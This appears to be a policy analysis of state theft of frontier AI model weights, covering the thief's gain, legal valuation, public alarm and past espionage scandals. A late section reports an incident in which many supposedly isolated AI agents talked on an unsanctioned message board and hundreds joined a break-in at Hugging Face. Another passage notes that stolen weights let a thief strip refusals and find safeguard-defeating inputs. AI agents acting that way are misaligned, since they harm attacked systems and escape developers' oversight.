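The assumption that both sides progress at the same rate may be wrong as well. If the victim improves twice as fast as the thief, the thief needs a year to match six months of the victim's progress. In Raschka's figures, the gap has not widened steadily since 2024, so Chinese developers have apparently kept pace so far, partly by distilling American models. If better defenses against distillation slow them down, a stolen model will be worth more.

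Finally, the thief in the example steals only once. An intruder who stays in the network can also take the next model, and the gain then returns to its starting level.

### Reasons to think the loss is small

Recent models have lost their lead quickly. Claude Fable 5 came out in early June 2026. A thief who copied it on the day of its release would have had one of the best models in the world, but by Raschka's dates Anthropic released a better one within three months. The thief's advantage over freely available models would have ended in less than five months, on November 4, when anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5, for free.

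If the theft became public eight months later, which is quite possible, the government might have to explain why the loss of an obsolete model was still an emergency.

Chips are the other big limit. According to Denain and Wu's figures, which cover slightly different periods, OpenAI's research computing budget for 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's. China's largest technology companies spend far more than those two, and the state could order companies to pool their chips, but a thief would still have less computing power than the lab it stole from. Even Anthropic may have run short. When it held back Mythos Preview in April, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the company probably lacked the chips to serve the model at scale. The same article cites early estimates that Anthropic might charge five times as much for Mythos as for its predecessor, so a thief could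 expect high running costs too.

Chinese developers also have good models already. *Red Lines (2026)*, a report on China's advanced AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems have "formidable capabilities" in areas such as coding and reasoning. The thief therefore gains only the capabilities it could not get from such models or through distillation, and these are worth much less than the whole stolen model.

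### Reasons to think it is large

If models now do much of the work of building better models, a state that steals one also gains the research labor it can do. The best evidence that they do comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

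The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4. If a stolen model gave the thief the same acceleration, the lasting gain with a six-month lead would be half a month at the bottom of the range, three months if the pace doubled, and almost four months at the top.

Those figures are probably too high for a thief. The thief's own models, a few months behind, already speed up its research, so s should count only the extra help from the stolen model. The thief also does not get the victim's chips, and METR and its critics disagree about how much chips contribute.

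In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than two times. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so software must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labor and chips matter about equally, labor must increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times. Anthropic staff have informally reported about twelve.

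Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers became so productive would also give them many more chips. Allowing for that cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. A thief can copy the model but not the data centers, so if Tadepalli is right, much of what makes Anthropic fast would stay with Anthropic after a theft. METR's evidence can't settle the question for outsiders, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. A spy inside its network might get that information along with the weights.

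*AI 2027*, the best-known depiction of a weight theft, centers on the stolen model's value for research. Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that OpenBrain uses for its own research. The previous model, Agent-1, had doubled the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, and Agent-2 raises it to triple the original pace. A thief that already had something like Agent-1 could do this work 50% faster with Agent-2 if it had enough chips. With a six-month lead, this speedup would be worth at most two lasting months in the example above.

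In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a related scenario from the AI Futures Project, DeepCent is more than six months behind when Chinese hackers steal Agent-2. DeepCent then fine-tunes the model for release under its own name. A real release would give investigators a model to test, but it would also turn the thief's hidden gain into visible lost revenue for the original developer. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, treats the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate problems. A thief who got both could keep benefiting from the secrets after the weights became obsolete.

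These scenarios are fiction, so they are not evidence of what a theft would do. But they do identify a real weakness in the public estimates of the gap, which leave out the kind of model a state would most want, one that nobody outside the lab can use. The thief might otherwise have no equivalent for a year. With a 12-month lead and s = 0.5, the lasting gain in the table is four months.

Misuse of the stolen model may matter more than the loss of the lead. The thief can run the model outside the developer's control and train away much of its tendency to refuse. Hackers could then use it freely to attack software whose flaws nobody has fixed yet. A few dozen chips might be enough for a small team, so a chip shortage would offer little protection. Access to the weights also makes it easier to find inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, and these inputs might work against American customers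 using the same model.

A hacker who uses a stolen model for one month to plant backdoors in American networks can keep using the backdoors after better models have become free. Theft of a publicly available model probably reduces the lead by a few months at first and by a month or two in the long run, which is hard to call a catastrophe. The case for a serious loss is much stronger if the model is unreleased and unusually good at hacking.

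### How a court would count the loss

Federal judges regularly put a price on stolen trade secrets because the US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise them on prison terms, recommend longer sentences for larger losses. The loss can be the harm the theft caused or the larger harm the thief intended. A judge needs only a reasonable estimate. According to the guideline notes quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the judge may use the stolen property's market value, the cost of developing the secret, or how much the crime reduced its value.

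These methods can lead to very different results. In *United States v. Xue*, about secrets taken from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, the government used development cost and market value to put the loss above $550 million, while the defendants put it at zero. The judge rejected the government's figure because prosecutors had not shown that the defendants meant to cause that much harm, as Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* explains.

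An appeals court had taken a similar view in *U.S. v. Pu* (Illinois State Bar Association, 2016). It threw out a three-year sentence that rested partly on an intended loss of $12 million, the amount two companies had spent developing the stolen secrets. Other courts have been more willing to use development cost. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1999) accepted Intel's research and development costs as the loss in a case where the stolen product had no market yet, which is close to the situation of an unreleased model.

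A judge could value the loss from a theft of model weights at a billion dollars or at nothing, depending on the measure used. Development cost would probably overstate the strategic loss, since the victim keeps the model and the thief's advantage may disappear within months. If the judge required proof of intended harm, a spy could argue that he planned for the victim never to notice the theft, and so never to lose any money.

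The law would also leave out most of what worries national security officials, because the sentencing guidelines count financial harm, and a shorter American lead or a better Chinese cyberattack has no obvious price. The guidelines add only four offense levels, according to JD Supra, when the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. When the court decided *Xue*, a loss above $550 million added 30 levels, the most the loss scale allowed. The dollar figure could therefore matter far more to the sentence than the benefit to a foreign government, and the guidelines would have treated a $600 million model and a $6 billion one alike.

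Actual cases give little guidance on measuring the loss. Ding's restitution for stealing Google's AI chip secrets came to about $190,000, while prosecutors put the loss from Williams's theft of hacking tools at more than $35 million, but these figures don't show whether the chip secrets or the tools were worth more. Orrick's *Money Is Time* (2016) points out that valuing a trade secret is hard even in civil suits, where lawyers can base the value on income, cost or market price, and that criminal defendants have less access to the victim's records. Defendants would therefore struggle to challenge a lab's own account of what its model cost.

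### What could be ready within days

The first figure reported would probably be the training cost. The lab knows roughly what it spent, and if it refused to say, reporters could get an estimate from Epoch AI the same day. A headline about a billion-dollar theft would be narrowly accurate but would reveal little about the harm.

If Anthropic were the victim, the fall in its share price would give another figure for the loss within minutes. That figure would reflect investors' guesses about lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so it would not measure what the thief had gained. The company might notify investors within days, but its lawyers would presumably choose cautious wording over a number.

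Analysts could also estimate the lead quickly. Raschka made his comparison on the same day that a major cryptography announcement made him curious about the gap. He could do the same for a stolen public model. For an unreleased one, the lab would first have to disclose how good it was, and it might not want to advertise what the thief had taken.

The effect on the thief's research would take much longer to measure. METR needed 11 weeks to study acceleration at a company that gave it access, and its estimate still ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. No evaluator will get that kind of access to a Chinese lab running a stolen model. A simple number might still spread despite the uncertainty. When METR published its findings, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with development going "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

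Within days, officials could learn about some of the harm a thief could do with the stolen model, because labs test their models for hacking and biological weapons skills before release, and sometimes before wider internal use. To find out how the thief had used the model, investigators would have to trace later attacks back to it, which could take years and might often be impossible.

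## Whether the public would be alarmed

A training cost, a fall in a share price and a rough estimate of the lead would matter politically only if they alarmed someone, and the effect would depend heavily on who was alarmed. Mass alarm is fear or anger among ordinary people, and it appears in polls, protests and calls to members of Congress. Elite alarm is the same reaction among legislators, officials, editors and experts, who can hold hearings, write bills and choose front-page stories. Market alarm appears in share prices.

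Elite alarm matters most for a reorganization, because Congress creates agencies and the president can redirect them, and neither has to wait for voters. In the 1999 affair over stolen nuclear secrets, alarm was strongest in Washington. Mass alarm helps by keeping attention on an issue after the first week and by making it politically risky for companies or rival agencies to block a change. Market alarm probably matters least, because it gets officials' attention within hours but also gives them a reason to reassure everyone. Even elite alarm isn't enough by itself, since there was plenty of it in the 2026 fight over distillation and no reorganization followed.

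### Why stolen data frightens few people

A theft of model weights lacks most of what makes an event frightening. Nobody gets hurt at the time. The victim is a rich company that still has its model, so its customers notice no change. Most people also have no personal reason to worry, as cardholders do when hackers steal credit card numbers.

In a 2017 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 43 percent of Americans were most concerned that cyberattacks would damage infrastructure, 34 percent that they would expose personal information, and only 22 percent that they would expose classified government information, the closest of the three to stolen weights.

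The closest real case is probably the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence used a software company's products to steal information from the Pentagon, the Treasury, nuclear labs and large companies. In *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* (The National Interest), Stanford political scientist Leah Matchett reported a poll of 2,500 Americans taken soon after the hack was discovered in December 2020. Only 48 percent had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it. When asked for their preferred response, 42 percent chose sanctions and another 42 percent chose an offensive cyber or physical operation. More than two-thirds preferred an offensive response to a hypothetical Russian attack that stole personal data in person. The gap is large, but the two cases aren't fully comparable, because the hypothetical theft was of personal data and the question called it an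 "attack".

The attack on the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 got much more attention. It halted a large share of the East Coast's gasoline transport, which gave drivers an obvious reason to notice. A week later, 85 percent of Americans knew about it, according to a YouGov poll that the Chicago Council cites. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because it is easier to have heard of an event than to have seen "some" news about it.

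### What survey experiments have found

To find out what drives these reactions, researchers have described different attacks to randomly chosen groups of people. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed realistic television news reports to 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. The attackers either derailed a train, killing seven passengers, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. In both scenarios, they used either hacking or conventional means. A control group saw no report. Respondents then rated their support for retaliatory strikes on a scale from 1 to 6.

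Support was about 0.4 points lower after a theft by hacking than after a deadly conventional attack. It was as high after a deadly cyberattack as after a deadly conventional one. But the 0.4-point difference came mainly from the British and Israeli samples. The 607 Americans showed no such pattern, so the result is much less useful for predicting what voters would tell Congress.

People in the control group, who had seen no report, supported strikes as strongly as those who had read about a deadly attack. A follow-up with 737 people found that the control group had been imagining a deadly attack. A government that announced a serious breach but refused to give details might therefore cause more alarm than one that said exactly which files were stolen.

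Deaths did matter to Americans in an experiment by Kreps and Das (2017), *Warring from the virtual to the real*. They recruited 2,000 people online and described a Russian cyberattack that either emptied bank accounts or caused deadly meltdowns at nuclear power plants. Support for airstrikes was about 32 percentage points higher after the meltdowns, which probably overstates the effect of deaths alone, since a nuclear meltdown is frightening for other reasons too. Support for sanctions was no different between the two versions, and at least three-quarters of Democrats, Republicans and independents backed them. Making the attack much larger, for instance by raising the bank losses from $3 billion to $30 billion, added less than 4 points to support for airstrikes, and that increase could have been due to chance. Politicians may therefore do little to change public support for retaliation by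 arguing over the exact value of a stolen model.

Other experiments disagree about how much damage matters. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans generally support retaliation in kind, and become more willing to escalate as economic damage and casualties rise. Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, found high support for retaliation regardless of scale. The certainty and timing of attribution mattered more. Together, these findings may mean that people readily support sanctions or a cyberattack in return, and that deaths matter mainly for military force. Reorganizing an agency doesn't require public support for military force, so the lack of deaths may be less of an obstacle than it first appears.

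The public may be alarmed even if the victim is a company. In Leal and Musgrave's experiment, whether the attackers hit a business, a hospital or the military mattered less than that an attack had happened, according to Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine. However, a business whose computers stop working is easier to sympathize with than one that has only had its product copied.

Hacking does not seem to be inherently less upsetting than conventional attacks. *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation* (Shandler, Gross and Canetti, 2023) pooled 18 experiments with 6,020 people. Cyberattacks caused 0.70 standard deviations more distress (anxiety, anger and perceived threat combined) than no attack, which is a large effect. They caused 0.07 less than conventional attacks with the same consequences, which is a very small difference. Because that comparison held the consequences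 equal, it does not show that a theft of files is as upsetting as a train crash. All the experiments also came from the researchers' own group, so any flaw in its usual methods would affect the whole analysis.

### How certain the public needs to be

Voters probably need less proof that China was responsible than a court would. In Jardine, Porter and Shandler's *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), 2,025 Americans chose between pairs of scenarios. In one, there might be a 70 percent chance that China was behind an attack, and in the other, a 40 percent chance that Britain was. The scenarios also varied in the proposed response and the risk of escalation.

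*Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (Georgia Tech, 2024) reports that public support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, with a threshold for support at about 60 percent certainty. The threshold depends on the suspect, and at 50 percent certainty people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Republicans cared more than Democrats about whether the suspect was an ally or a rival.

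Kreps and Das, by contrast, found no appreciable difference between telling people that Russia was "probably" responsible and telling them it was "almost certainly" responsible. The most likely explanation is that people find percentages easier to compare than adverbs. Intelligence agencies usually publish words rather than percentages, and their "likely" can fall on either side of the 60 percent threshold. Most voters would not know this and would judge by what they already thought of China.

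Agreement between the parties had a more reliable effect. When Kreps and Das told people that the finding had bipartisan support, backing for sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack and airstrikes each rose by about 6 points. Party leaders disagreed about the SolarWinds hack. President-elect Joe Biden promised to impose substantial costs on those responsible, while President Trump tweeted that the media had exaggerated and that everything was under control. A president who played down a weight theft could probably reduce public alarm a good deal, at least among the president's own supporters.

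### What the experiments leave out

Experiments may overstate public alarm because respondents have to pay attention to the attack, while much of the public can ignore a real one, as it more or less did with SolarWinds. Researchers also usually record people's feelings within minutes, while a bill takes months to pass. Their respondents answer without hearing from a lab's lawyers, a Chinese denial or the two parties' talking points.

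Most of these experiments also measure attitudes toward retaliation, but someone can want to punish China and still see no reason for a federal agency to inspect American labs. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (Shandler, Dor and Canetti, 2022) is more relevant. It argues that cyberattacks reduce trust in government and make people more willing to give up civil liberties. That willingness would help a proposal to vet or monitor lab employees, though lower trust in government might hurt it.

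*Fear over facts* (Dor, Shandler and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey that happened to question the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. Respondents became more convinced of their original opinion, whether they had thought cyberattacks dangerous or harmless. If Americans reacted to a weight theft in the same way, it would mostly harden the views they already had about AI and China.

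No published poll appears to have asked Americans how they would react to the theft of a model's weights. Tabletop exercises about advanced AI sometimes include such thefts, and *AI 2027* drew on about 25 exercises. But the players take the roles of governments and companies, and they have chosen to take part in an exercise about AI, so the exercises are a better guide to elite alarm than to public alarm.

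### What Americans think about AI and China

Americans are worried about AI, but fewer worry about competition with China than about control and jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

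The pollsters also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said so of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). The parties differed more over international competition than over human control.

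A Politico poll published earlier that month found a similar tension. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead over China and other countries.

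Many people don't believe there is an American lead to lose. More than a third of Americans told the Pew Research Center that China was the global leader in AI (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a research firm. Most respondents thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, though they trusted it less. A theft that cut the American lead by a month or two would mean little to people who think China is already winning. They might instead see it as an explanation of how China had caught up.

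Politicians could describe the same theft in different ways. "China has closed part of the gap" appeals to a concern that slightly under half the public rates highly. "A foreign government is running a powerful AI with its safeguards removed" appeals to the fear of losing control, which is far more widespread. An alarmed public could still be badly divided about what to do, because fear of losing control can also be a reason to slow down or strictly regulate the American labs, while fear of China is a reason to move faster. Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

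The public might not trust the government to handle such a theft. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job with it.

### Alarm in Washington

Legislators need less persuading. In July 2026 they were already targeting Chinese models that they said relied on stolen American technology, according to International Business Times' *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech To Build AI Models* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published in November, accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Politicians who talk this way about cheap software would presumably use stronger language about theft by a foreign state.

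Writers and editors are less united. In *It's hard to feel sorry for AI companies*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Collins (2026) wrote that China was giving the companies "a taste of their own medicine". Collins was discussing the copying of models through their answers, and the theft of weights by an intelligence service would probably get more sympathy. But some writers would still ask why anyone should feel sorry for the lab.

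Members of Congress would also know more than their voters, because those on the intelligence committees could receive classified briefings on what the stolen model could do. Washington could therefore be alarmed while most of the public was not. Alarm in Washington alone would probably be enough to produce an executive order or a provision in the annual defense bill. It would be less likely to produce a large new agency with power over private companies, because the companies would fight it.

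### The break-in at Hugging Face

A July 2026 incident shows how Americans react to an AI security failure with no foreign enemy. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

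In some ways, the story was more likely to alarm the public than a weight theft would be. Everyone knew whose agents were responsible, and AI systems acting against their developer's wishes are close to what most of the public says it fears. Still, the early reaction came largely from experts and officials. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported renewed calls for regulation and for other ways of testing frontier models. According to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), the FBI declined to comment while others asked for more transparency.

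It is hard to say how much the incident alarmed ordinary people. The high levels of concern in the September polls could be a lasting effect of it, but they could equally come from worries about jobs or from the AI industry's warnings.

The main legal response took four months and was a state lawsuit, which can be expensive for a company but is not a reorganization. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

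The political effects are harder to trace. AI Force, a new agency, was a response to the industry's September calls for a slowdown. If the break-in helped prompt those calls, it may have contributed to the agency's creation, but through a few executives rather than public pressure. That would fit the view that elite alarm matters most. The link is a guess, though, because the companies had other reasons to worry by then.

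A weight theft would give politicians a foreign culprit, whereas anyone who wanted to blame somebody for the Hugging Face break-in had to blame OpenAI. More members of Congress would probably care about a theft, and sooner. As with distillation, they could punish China without deciding what to do about the labs.

### What would happen to the shares

Anthropic is the only leading lab whose shares would directly reflect a theft of its models. Past thefts suggest its share price could fall by widely varying amounts. Google's shares fell less than 1 percent the day after it announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Shares in F5, a network equipment company, fell roughly 10 percent the day after it disclosed in October 2025 that state hackers had taken source code for its main product. SolarWinds lost about 40 percent of its value in the week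 after its breach became public.

The two larger falls involved companies whose customers had reason to fear for their own security. SolarWinds had unknowingly sent its customers malicious updates, and the code stolen from F5 could help hackers find flaws in equipment its customers were using. Anthropic's customers would be at less direct risk, which suggests a fall closer to F5's than to SolarWinds's, or smaller. But Anthropic depends on its models far more than Google did on the files it lost in 2010. Investors would also worry about new regulation, expensive security work and a delay to the next model. They would worry most if the thief seemed likely to sell access to the stolen model.

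Even a very large fall in stock prices might not lead to a reorganization of government. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, nearly $600 billion, after DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could build a strong model cheaply. It was the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history at the time. Politicians called it a wake-up call, but the government did not reorganize its security agencies.

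### If someone used the stolen model in an attack

The public would be much more likely to take a theft seriously if someone later used the stolen model to hurt people. For example, hackers might use it to shut down hospitals or a power grid, and patients might die. News reports would then show the victims, blame a foreign enemy and trace the attack back to the theft. Journalists would ask who had known about the theft and what they had done about it.

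Investigators might never prove that the attackers had used the stolen model, but politicians might not wait for proof. If the government had already announced that China had a stolen American model, many people would assume that the model was behind the next serious Chinese cyberattack. False reports can also cause fear. Ryan Shandler, a researcher on several of the experiments, gives the example of a supposed cyberattack on a water plant in Florida, which news reports treated as a major attack even though an employee's mistake had caused the incident.

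A deadly attack using the stolen model would make it harder to judge the effect of the theft itself. Congress would be responding largely to the deaths, and might have passed the same laws if the attackers had used a model that anyone could download.

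## Espionage scandals that changed security agencies

Governments have several times changed their security institutions after spy scandals that did little direct harm to ordinary citizens. Four notable cases are the Soviet atomic spies of the 1940s, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, China's alleged theft of American warhead designs, and the hack of the US government's personnel records. Investigators proved who was responsible in only some of these cases, so together they are a fair test of how much proof a reorganization requires.

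### The atomic spies, 1945 to 1950

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa on September 5, 1945, with more than a hundred secret documents. A newspaper and several government offices turned him away, and the police took him in only after men from the embassy broke into his apartment. His documents showed that Soviet military intelligence had informants in Canada's civil service, armed forces and research laboratories. One was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who worked on reactors in Montreal and had given the Soviets small samples of enriched uranium.

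Canada's government kept the affair secret for five months while it consulted London and Washington. In February 1946 an American radio commentator broke the story, and within two weeks Canada had appointed a royal commission and detained about a dozen suspects. Few people doubted who was responsible, since the documents came from the Soviet embassy. Moscow admitted within days that its staff had received secret information, but said the information was of little value.

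Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, did far more damage. In June 1945, a month before the Americans first tested the plutonium bomb, he gave the Soviets a detailed description of it. Investigators identified him in 1949 through the Venona decrypts, but they could not reveal the decrypts in court, so they had to persuade him to confess. He did so in January 1950, and a British judge sentenced him to 14 years after a hearing of less than two hours.

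The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American design. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, drawing on Soviet sources, later estimated one or two years. Those estimates fit the test in September 1951 of a more original Soviet design, which was lighter and much more powerful. Even so, a shortage of uranium may have delayed the project more than a lack of knowledge did. The Soviets had very little uranium until they seized a stock in Germany in 1945. Stolen blueprints could not make up for that shortage, just as stolen model weights cannot make up for a lack of chips.

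Canada responded first. In 1946 it set up the Security Panel, a committee of senior officials that coordinated security across departments, and in 1948 the cabinet adopted rules for vetting civil servants. Canada had done little peacetime vetting before, so the Gouzenko affair was probably the main reason for these changes.

In 1947 a British cabinet committee began studying the problem of Communists in secret work, and in March 1948 Prime Minister Clement Attlee announced that the government would remove them, along with fascists. The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia a few weeks earlier had made this easier. But the check was still mainly a search of the files of MI5, the domestic security service, and the atomic physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had passed it more than once. A month after his conviction, Attlee appointed a committee to consider "positive vetting", in which investigators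 actively look into a candidate's past. The government adopted it within two years. By then another atomic physicist and two British diplomats had fled to the Soviet Union, and American officials were pressing for stricter checks. The Fuchs case started the reform, but it might have stalled without these later events.

In the United States, the effect of the scandals is much harder to separate from changes already under way. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in August 1946 to take over the bomb program from the Army, but Senator Brien McMahon had introduced the bill in December 1945, before the public heard of Gouzenko. The spy news mostly affected what the law said about secrecy. Senators turned the bill's section on disseminating scientific information into a section on controlling it. The final law made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone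 produced it, required FBI checks on the commission's staff and allowed the death penalty for the worst leaks. It also largely ended nuclear cooperation with Britain and Canada, although both had helped build the bomb.

President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in March 1947. The Canadian spy ring was one reason, but a bigger one was probably the Republicans' victory in the 1946 elections, after they campaigned against Communists in government. By the time Fuchs was arrested in February 1950, the Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China's civil war had already alarmed Americans. A week after the arrest, Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed to have a list of Communists in the State Department. In September Congress overrode Truman's veto to pass the Internal Security Act, which created a board that could make Communist organizations register. It is unclear how much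 Fuchs's case contributed, because the act's supporters had drafted much of it in 1948 and the Korean War had begun that June.

### Aldrich Ames, 1994

Ames worked in counterintelligence, so he knew about nearly every Soviet official secretly helping the CIA. In June 1985 he gave the KGB documents that identified more than ten of the most important. The KGB arrested people so quickly that the CIA's Soviet division knew by the end of the year that something was badly wrong. In *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed failures at the CIA for the loss of virtually all its Soviet agents, ten of whom the Soviets executed.

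The CIA took years to find the culprit. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000. In January 1990 the investigator looking into his finances left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the work. Ames passed a polygraph in 1991. Later that year a joint team from the CIA and the FBI listed 198 employees with access to the betrayed cases, and in 1992 it matched many of Ames's bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him on February 21, 1994.

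Aldrich Ames pleaded guilty in April 1994, which settled whether he had spied for Moscow. The CIA could also count the agents it had lost, though it could not always tell who had betrayed them. Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had fired in 1983, had known about some of the same cases. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who began spying for Moscow in 1979, had named some of the same people, but the government did not learn this until years later.

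According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the arrests caused "outrage and alarm across the country". Some members of Congress wanted to cut aid to Russia. President Clinton expelled Russia's senior intelligence officer in Washington but warned against letting the case disrupt relations with Moscow.

The first reorganization after the Ames case took ten weeks. On May 3, Clinton signed a directive that created a National Counterintelligence Center and new boards for policy and operations. It also put a senior FBI official in charge of a key counterespionage group at the CIA, as the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Alters Counterspy Net in Wake of Ames Case* (1994) reported. Clinton signed it on the morning of a Senate hearing on a more drastic plan by Senators Dennis DeConcini and John Warner to give the FBI overall responsibility for counterintelligence. The heads of both the CIA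 and the FBI opposed the plan. DeConcini pointed out that ten earlier efforts to make the two agencies cooperate had failed.

Congress also passed a law, which Clinton signed on October 14, less than eight months after the arrest. The Senate report *Committee Activities of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1995) lists the main provisions. Anyone with a security clearance had to let investigators see their financial and travel records. Agencies had to tell the FBI immediately when classified information had reached a foreign government. The law also brought physical searches for intelligence purposes under the secret court that already approved wiretaps. Congress did not put the FBI in overall charge, and Clinton's directive may have helped prevent that.

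Ames's arrest gave senators the votes to pass this law, but much of its content was four years old. Senators David Boren and William Cohen had introduced a similar bill in 1990, after a panel spent a year reviewing past American espionage cases. At the May hearing, recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Counterintelligence* (1995), Cohen said the bill had "languished" through two Congresses because it looked like a relic of the Cold War. He thought it quite possible that the bill would have led to Ames's capture much sooner.

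The reforms did not solve the problem. They gave the FBI a larger role in catching spies while Hanssen, still undetected, worked there, and he went back to spying for Moscow in 1999. In January 2001, less than seven years after the directive that followed Ames's arrest, the White House announced another counterintelligence directive in *The Presidential Decision Directive on CI-21* (2001). The FBI arrested Hanssen the next month. Congress acted again in 2002, and Michelle Van Cleave, who led the resulting office, judged two decades later that American counterintelligence still had many of the same systemic difficulties (Van Cleave (2023)).

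### The warhead designs, 1999

In 1995 an American intelligence agency obtained a classified Chinese document that described seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, a compact and powerful warhead for submarine missiles. The document contained details that were still highly sensitive, but nobody was sure when it was written or why someone had given it to the Americans.

The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, opened an inquiry with some help from the FBI. A panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, criticized the inquiry's narrow scope in *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999). The investigators had examined only one of the seven warheads and had considered only the laboratories' bomb designers as possible sources. But key information on the W-88 had been available to many government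 and military bodies since at least 1983 and could have leaked from any of them.

The New York Times revealed the suspected theft on March 6, 1999. Two days later Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, was fired on the Energy Department's orders. That December prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, but not with giving any of it to China. Lee had copied weapons codes onto an unsecured computer network and portable tapes, some of which investigators never found. After nine months in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to a single count in September 2000 and went free. The judge apologized to him and said that the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation".

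The government thus never proved who gave China the warhead information, if any one person did. Officials also disagreed about how much China had gained. The House Select Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), usually called the Cox report after the committee's chairman, Christopher Cox, opens by asserting that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. The House had originally created the committee, in June 1998, to investigate whether satellite exports had helped China's missile program, as the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* explains. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*.

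An intelligence community assessment in April 1999 concluded that espionage had probably sped up China's development of future warheads. But it could not establish how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources, its own research or talks with American scientists, and it found no new Chinese weapon in service as a result. In a critique of the Cox report, Johnston, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and colleagues disputed its allegations of nuclear theft.

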